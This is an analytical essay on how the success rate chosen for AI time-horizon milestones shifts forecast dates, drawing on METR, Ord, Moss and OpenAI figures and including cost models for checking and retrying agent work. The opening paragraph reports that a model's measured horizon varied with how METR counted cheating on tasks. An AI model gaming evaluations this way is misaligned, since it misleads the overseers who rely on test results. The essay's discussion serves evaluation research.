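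METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50 percent success were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR considered none of them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 18 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. If a month of work is 167 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the one-month milestone by the highest estimate but was almost 16 months away from it by the lowest.

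Better detection would not remove the problem entirely. METR believes the prompts in its scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup could change the horizon even with the same model and tasks.

### How long after T50 the other horizons arrive

In May 2025, Ord calculated waiting times for higher success rates, assuming a constant hazard rate and a seven-month doubling time. The same calculation works for any success curve and any doubling time.

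Let D be the doubling time and M the length of the milestone task. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is T50 today, it reaches M after

D × log2(M/T50)

The horizon for another threshold, Tq, reaches M after

D × log2(M/Tq)

Subtracting the first wait from the second gives the delay:

delay = D × log2(T50/Tq)

M cancels out, so the delay is the same for an hour-long task as for a month-long one. The table applies the rule to the three success curves, assuming a doubling time of four months.

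| Success curve | T50/T80 | Delay to 80 percent | T50/T99 | Delay to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 6.5 months | 69 | 24 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 5 | 9 months | 200 | 31 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 11 months | 1,160 | 41 months |

The delays are calculated from fitted curves, and no one has observed those at a 99 percent success rate. The three curves differ by less than five months at 80 percent but by almost a year and a half at 99 percent, where there are hardly any data to choose between them.

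The delay depends just as much on the doubling time. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR reported in January 2026 for models released since 2023. METR also reported 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. With the log-logistic curve, the delay to 80 percent is about 7 months at the shortest of these doubling times and 15 months at the longest. The delay to 99 percent ranges from 22 to 49 months. METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had lengthened the 50 percent horizons of recent models, so the 89-day figure is probably slightly too short.

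METR's results allow a rough test of the rule at 80 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. The 80 percent horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were about half an hour in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes in February 2026. The 80 percent horizon therefore took between 9 and 12 months to reach the same 59 minutes. At seven months per doubling, Ord's constant-hazard model had predicted 11 months, while the fourfold gap measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 and 80 percent horizons implied 14. With a four-month doubling time, the same gap would have implied 8.

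### When the curve changes shape

The rule assumes that the success curve keeps its shape as horizons grow. If agents improve on long tasks faster than they become reliable on short ones, T50 grows faster than T80 and the delay gets longer. METR's data show no clear change of this kind, but some evidence from real work does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

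Two success rates determine a log-logistic curve. The values below come from placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

| Month | β | T50 | T80 | T50/T80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 |

On this calculation, T50 grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling time of five months, while T80 grew by less than a third. T80 would have gone from two doublings behind T50 to three.

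Both T80 values are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those used to calculate them, so they could easily be wrong. Researchers may also have given their agents different tasks in October than in March. Success rates vary widely with the kind of task. OpenAI reports rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models.

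Naam reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. He adjusted OpenAI's success rates upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and got an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. He also concludes that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. He estimates about nine minutes for Google, which published similar data for a single period.

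These horizons are far shorter than METR's. Naam extrapolated METR's 80 percent horizons to newer models using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The resulting figure was 33 times OpenAI's. That gap is five doublings, or 20 months at METR's pace, so the choice between test tasks and real work can move a milestone's date by more than the choice between 50 and 80 percent success. Part of the gap probably comes from METR's use of people new to each project.

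### A month-long task under different trends

The delay rule also assumes a constant doubling time, which may not be true. Moss fitted several growth trends to METR's data and calculated when each would reach a one-month horizon. In his linear trend, ability rises steadily and horizons double every 4.3 months. In the quadratic and power-law trends, the doubling time shortens. The table gives the mean date for each trend.

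| Trend | 50 percent | 80 percent, typical | 80 percent, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The typical horizon applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and the marginal horizon applies to a task drawn at random. Under the linear trend, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent delays the milestone by 5 months on the typical definition and 25 months on the marginal one. Under the two faster trends, the delay is about 3 months on the typical definition and 14 to 17 months on the marginal one.

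The choice of trend moves the 50 percent date by 10 months, from November 2027 to September 2028. Using an 80 percent threshold instead of 50 percent moves the date by less than that under the typical definition and by more under the marginal one.

Kwa and Barry of METR argue that Moss's marginal horizons are far too short, and a method Barry tried on Opus 4.6, which doesn't use a formula, supports their view. With METR's shared slope, T50 is 5.2 times T80. At Moss's 4.3 months per doubling, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% delays the milestone by about 10 months and moves the linear date to July 2029. For a one-month task, the threshold and the trend then affect the date about equally.

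For longer tasks, the trend matters more. Moss also calculated dates for a horizon of 125 years.

| Trend | 50 percent | 80 percent, typical | 80 percent, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power-law | June 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

The linear trend gives the same delays as before, 5 and 25 months, consistent with the delay rule. Under the other two trends, the marginal delay is about two months shorter than for a month-long task, because horizons are growing faster by then. But the gap between the linear and quadratic dates at 50 percent has grown from 10 months to 31, because small differences in the growth rate add up over time. A given change of threshold still shifts each date by a fixed number of doublings.

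Moss found that four trends fit METR's results about equally well: the linear, quadratic and power-law trends, and one in which ability levels off, so that AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon. For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR had found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic increase in the horizon itself. Moss's main analysis covers a shorter period because it uses only the revised suite. In his comment on Moss's post, Kwa guessed that an exponential trend and one growing slightly faster would fit best over the whole period.

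For the linear trend at 50 percent success, Moss's 95 percent interval for the date runs from March 2028 to May 2029. He warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

The date also depends on the starting point. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four months from there, they would reach one month (167 hours) in about May 2027, 16 months before Moss's linear date. If a month meant 730 hours, the date would be early 2028.

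### Forecasts at 50 percent

Forecasts of horizons have a short record, but one from January 2026 quickly went out of date. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Continuing the trend since 2019 would have given slightly less than 20 hours, but she forecast more because growth might have sped up.

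Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative", though she did not take the 12 hours literally because the suite had so few very long tasks.

Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" fell within her forecast range in May. GPT-5.6 Sol then had three possible horizons, depending on how cheating was counted. The lowest, 11.3 hours, was below her range and would not have set a record. The other two, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, were far above her range. Her forecast specified a success rate and a test suite, but scoring it in June would also have required a rule for cheating.

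The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in November 2026 because of evidence about the pace of AI progress rather than time horizons. The biggest influence, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

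If horizons double twice as fast, every delay in the four-month table halves. With the log-logistic curve, 80 percent success would follow 50 percent after less than 5 months, and 99 percent after about 15 months. But the four-month doubling time may already include some of the acceleration, and METR's estimate was for Anthropic's progress in general rather than time horizons. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

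### An eight-hour task at 50, 80 and 99 percent

An eight-hour task is short enough to compare with measurements. The table starts from Mythos Preview's horizons in May 2026 and assumes a four-month doubling time. METR never measured the 99 percent horizon, so its range comes from applying the three curves to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | When the horizon reaches eight hours |
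|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | at least 16 hours | February to May 2026, as measured |
| 80 percent | 3 hours 6 minutes | about October 2026, extrapolated |
| 99 percent | 50 seconds to 14 minutes | January 2028 to June 2029, extrapolated |

At a 50 percent success rate, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised suite, short of the eight-hour milestone. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, but its confidence interval started at 5.3 hours, and Barry's adjustment for noisy human times reduced the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. The evidence that Mythos Preview passed eight hours is stronger, because the lower end of its interval is above that length.

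At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on METR's kind of task had to grow 2.6-fold from its May value to reach the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold. If the trend continued, that would take about five and a half months, until the autumn of 2026. Naam's figures imply a similar date. An estimate 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but it is based on benchmark scores rather than runs on long tasks.

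METR's revised suite could confirm such a result only roughly, because it has just 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if all of them took exactly eight hours and gave independent results, a measured success rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of real research tasks of four to eight hours, below even the 50 percent threshold. On METR's suite, an agent with a 16-hour T50 and a typical slope would complete about 70 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks. A forecast about "eight-hour tasks" can therefore come true on a test suite while most such tasks inside an AI company still need a person.

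Mythos Preview's 99 percent horizon would have to grow 34-fold under a constant hazard, about 100-fold under the log-logistic curve and almost 600-fold under the Weibull. The main obstacle at this success rate is measurement. METR estimates that checking the result directly would take about 300 varied tasks of around eight hours each. Timing one successful person on each task would take 2,400 hours, almost as much as all the human attempts in the original study. The total could be twice that, because many human attempts at tasks this long fail.

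## Which success rate a milestone should require

For a milestone such as "AI that can do a month-long task," forecasters could keep METR's 50 percent success rate, require 99 percent or more, require agents to match people's success rate, or set the rate according to how serious failures would be.

### Keeping 50 percent

METR uses 50 percent as its headline threshold because it can measure that horizon best, and its 80 percent horizons have grown at a similar pace. This makes T50 a good choice for tracking growth, because the growth rate affects a long-range forecast far more than the threshold does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, whose 39-minute horizon was eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If each doubling took twice as long, that would add another 4.8 years, but if o1's true horizon were half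 as long, that would add only 0.6 years. By the same calculation, switching to an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long would add 1.4 years.

Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI drew a similar conclusion soon after METR published its paper. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), he asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Part of his answer was that the one-hour horizon becomes much shorter at the success rates real work requires. He therefore put more weight on the seven-month doubling time than on the horizon itself.

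Neither reason for choosing 50 percent helps show that AI has reached a particular level. An agent with a T50 of 16 hours fails half of all 16-hour tasks, and METR warned in January 2026 that people cannot simply delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50 percent horizon.

T50 has also become harder to measure for the best models. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Claude Mythos Preview's T80 is about three hours, and METR has timed people on far more tasks near that length than near the model's longer T50. T80 still depends on the fitted slope, but researchers can check it against the model's actual success rate on three-hour tasks.

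### Demanding 99 percent

Much useful work needs a success rate above 50 percent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord writes that useful work may require success rates of 80, 99 or even 99.9999 percent. METR's January note puts the requirement at 98 percent or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check. Ho thinks real tasks often need at least 95 percent, citing self-driving cars as the classic example, but concedes that the right rate for work in general is unclear.

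When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, mainly on the grounds that a graph requiring only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance. At all."

That goes too far, because a longer T50 normally comes with a higher success rate on shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about half of hour-long tasks in early 2025, while METR's typical curve implies that Mythos Preview would pass about 92 percent of them. But Marcus is right that a T50 of 16 hours doesn't show that an agent is 99 percent reliable at any task length.

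A 99 percent milestone has a different problem. As Marcus acknowledges, there are no data at 95 or 99 percent, so any estimate of T99 depends on the assumed curve, and nobody could tell when an agent had reached the milestone. Even under the constant-hazard model, Mythos Preview's horizon at 99.9999 percent is less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any real task.

A developer can still test for 99 percent reliability on one narrow job. If an agent processes 299 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it gets at least 99 percent of such invoices right. The same test for month-long tasks would need about 300 different tasks, and people would have to work about 50,000 hours to do each one once and time it.

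### How often people succeed

People also fall short of 99 percent success on METR's tasks. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95 percent) at the single-step tasks and 286 of 558 attempts (51 percent) at the longer ones. The success curve for people falls from 50 percent at about 1.5 hours to a little over 20 percent at 12 hours, and to about 7 percent if extended to a working month. A milestone that requires 50 or 80 percent success on month-long tasks may therefore require AI to do much better than METR's data show people doing.

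But those data are a poor measure of what people can do. METR's payment scheme and the mix of abilities distort the curve. Kwa and colleagues also report that many of the people who failed lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted.

People who lack background on a task can do worse work as well as take longer. On one issue from METR's code, a maintainer finished in 20 minutes with full marks. A contractor took 113 minutes and got a quarter of the marks, because the solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

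Other choices may have raised the human success rate. People could use AI tools on the eight-hour research problems, and METR removed single-step tasks that more than one person had failed.

### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

An online analysis, probably from January 2026, replaced the fixed threshold with METR's human curve. I infer the date because the analysis discusses METR's December result for Claude Opus 4.5 but uses METR's horizon estimates from before their revision at the end of January.

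The analysis defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. METR's log-logistic curves become straight lines when the log odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length:

log odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, a is the log odds on a one-minute task, and b is the drop each time the task length doubles. The agent's line crosses the human line where

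log2(t) = (a_agent − a_human) / (b_agent − b_human)

For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58, so its success rate starts higher but falls faster as tasks get longer. Although GPT-5's T50 is only 137 minutes, it is more reliable than METR's human group on tasks shorter than 269 minutes, where the lines cross, and less reliable on longer ones.

Opus 4.5's slope was about 0.40, almost the same as the human slope, so the two lines are nearly parallel and cross only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The next table shows how sensitive the crossing point is for an agent whose a is 0.75 higher than the human value.

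| Agent's slope minus human slope | Human time at which the lines cross |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 hours |
| 0.05 | 23 days |
| 0.02 | 370,000 years |

The author warned readers not to read too much into the estimate of 444 billion minutes, because it becomes extremely sensitive to errors when the slopes are close. On the fitted curves, both people and Opus 4.5 would also complete only a few in a million tasks of that length.

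The human data matter just as much. The author repeated the calculation for a hypothetical group of better-motivated people who complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent on METR's curve. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 36 minutes, less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

The author still believes that fixed thresholds understate progress. Before Opus 4.5, human-relative horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for T50. The author concludes that METR needs better human data, and that a long wait for month-long 80 percent horizons would not show that human-level AI is far off.

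A commenter objected that the agents' slopes had not moved steadily toward the human slope. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant among OpenAI's models, but conceded that across all companies it became significant only with Opus 4.5. The commenter also asked what a 50 percent chance of completing a year-long task would mean for a person, since someone who failed could presumably keep working. The author answered that very long tasks on METR's scale might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a lot of routine work.

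The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's huge horizon came from unexpected failures on short tasks. This points to a serious flaw in the method. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, which can push the crossing point further away, so an agent's horizon can fall when it passes more tasks. A milestone shouldn't depend on such a measure. By this method, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of at least millions of years, but only about 90 hours on the curve METR got after changing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes.

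Comparing success rates at one fixed task length avoids this problem. At eight hours, METR's human curve gives a success rate of about 28 percent, while the typical agent curve gives about 65 percent for Mythos Preview. The comparison depends on the quality of the human data, which METR could improve by recruiting people with the right expertise and paying them to keep trying.

### When failures are cheap

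Beating people at a task doesn't necessarily make an agent worth using, and an agent that fails more often than people may still save money. Suppose each attempt costs r to run and c to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the expected cost E includes one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, the cost of starting again:

E = r + c + (1 − p) × E

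Solving for E gives

E = (r + c) / p

If a person would charge H for the same work, the agent is cheaper when its success rate p is greater than (r + c)/H.

For example, suppose an eight-hour task costs $1,200 when a person does it, an agent costs $100 per run, and the checker earns $150 an hour. The run cost is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would.

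| Checking time per attempt | Cost per success at 50 percent | Cost per success at 80 percent | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500 | $313 | 21 percent |
| 4 hours | $1,400 | $875 | 58 percent |
| 6 hours | $2,000 | $1,250 | 83 percent |

An agent with a success rate well below 50 percent still saves money if checking its work takes an hour, but if checking takes six hours, even an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time costs more than having a person do the task.

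Few studies have measured how long checking takes. When METR tested models on issues from its own code, maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a solution and contractors needed 8. Some of the issues took a maintainer only 5 minutes to fix. For those, a 3.5-minute check would require a success rate of 70 percent to break even, before counting the cost of the run, although easier issues were generally quicker to check.

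A cost model posted online in February 2026 applies the same reasoning to the Weibull curve. It assumes that running the agent costs $17.60 for each hour of human work it replaces, that checking takes a fifth of the human time, and that people cost $150 an hour. Under these assumptions, an agent pays off above a success rate of about 32 percent, so a user would care about T32, which is longer than T50. Checking accounts for 63 percent of the agent's cost, so quicker checking would help more than cheaper computing. That figure depends on the one-fifth share, which was assumed rather than measured.

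In the model, checking intermediate results also saves money. For an agent with a T50 of 40 hours, an 80-hour job costs $11,741 in one piece but about $5,100 in eight separately checked stages, because a failure then wastes only one stage. This works only if the job divides cleanly and the checker can recognize a bad stage before the next one starts.

### When retrying does not help

Agents often fail the same task every time, but the formula (r + c)/p and the online model both assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The online model therefore gives an agent with a 16 percent chance of completing a month-long plan an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

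The agent in the earlier example always passes a third of its tasks, always fails another third and has an even chance on the rest. For its overall success rate of 50 percent and an hour of checking, the formula gives an expected cost of $500. But a user who never gives up would keep paying forever on the third that the agent always fails.

A more sensible user hands the task to a person after a few failures. The table compares this agent with one that has a 50% chance of success on every task, and includes the cost of the person's work.

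| Attempts before a person takes over | Even chance on every task | Thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $850 | $850 |
| 2 | $675 | $875 |
| 4 | $544 | $998 |

Each additional attempt saves money for the agent with an even chance on every task, but even a second attempt raises the cost for the other agent. After that agent fails once, the task is probably one it can't do, and its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is only 17 percent, below the 21 percent needed. The rule that p must exceed (r + c)/H still correctly shows whether a single attempt is worthwhile, but not whether to try again.

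### When failures go unnoticed or do damage

Checkers also make mistakes. When METR had several people score the same solutions, the correlation between contractors' scores was 50 to 60 percent, compared with 88 to 91 percent for maintainers.

Suppose a checker spends an hour on each attempt and misses one failure in ten. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 9 percent of the results the checker accepts are wrong. The success rate the agent needs then depends on how much an undetected failure costs. The next table uses the same $1,200 task and assumes for simplicity that the person would make no undetected mistakes.

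| Cost of one undetected failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 54 percent |
| $100,000 | 91 percent |
| $1,000,000 | 99 percent |

Some failures do damage before anyone can check the result, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. If every failed run causes $10,000 of damage, the agent needs a success rate of about 92 percent even with a perfect checker, because each failed retry adds to the damage.

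These cases show when Marcus and Ord are right to ask for 99 percent, and why 50 percent can be enough for a programmer who reads and tests everything an agent writes. METR's suite mostly resembles the programmer's situation, since a program scores every task and few tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent's horizon on those tasks doesn't show how it would perform in jobs where mistakes do serious damage.

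### What a milestone should specify

A milestone needs to specify a success rate, and the best rate depends on how the milestone will be used. For a general claim that AI "can do" tasks of some length, 80 percent on the first attempt is a reasonable choice, because it is the highest rate at which METR publishes horizons and it excludes agents that fail as often as they succeed. Forecasters interested in a particular job should instead work out the rate from the costs of checking and failure.

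The success rate is only one of five things a milestone should specify. The table gives an example for a month-long task.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Task population | Tasks drawn at random from new software projects that take people 150 to 185 working hours |
| Human reference group | Professionals with experience in the field, access to the project's documents and pay for every hour worked |
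| Success rate | At least 80 percent |
| Number of attempts | One, with no human help or checking along the way |
| Scoring rule | Two of the project's maintainers must accept the work, and any cheating counts as a failure |

The task population needs to be explicit because even METR's changes to its suite affected what it measured. When METR introduced the revised suite in January 2026, it said the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The words "drawn at random" also matter because, in Moss's analysis, horizons were much shorter for random tasks than for tasks of average difficulty.

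Testing this milestone would still take a lot of human labor. Measuring a success rate near 80 percent to within 10 percentage points requires about 60 independent tasks, and having one person complete each task would take about 10,000 hours in total.
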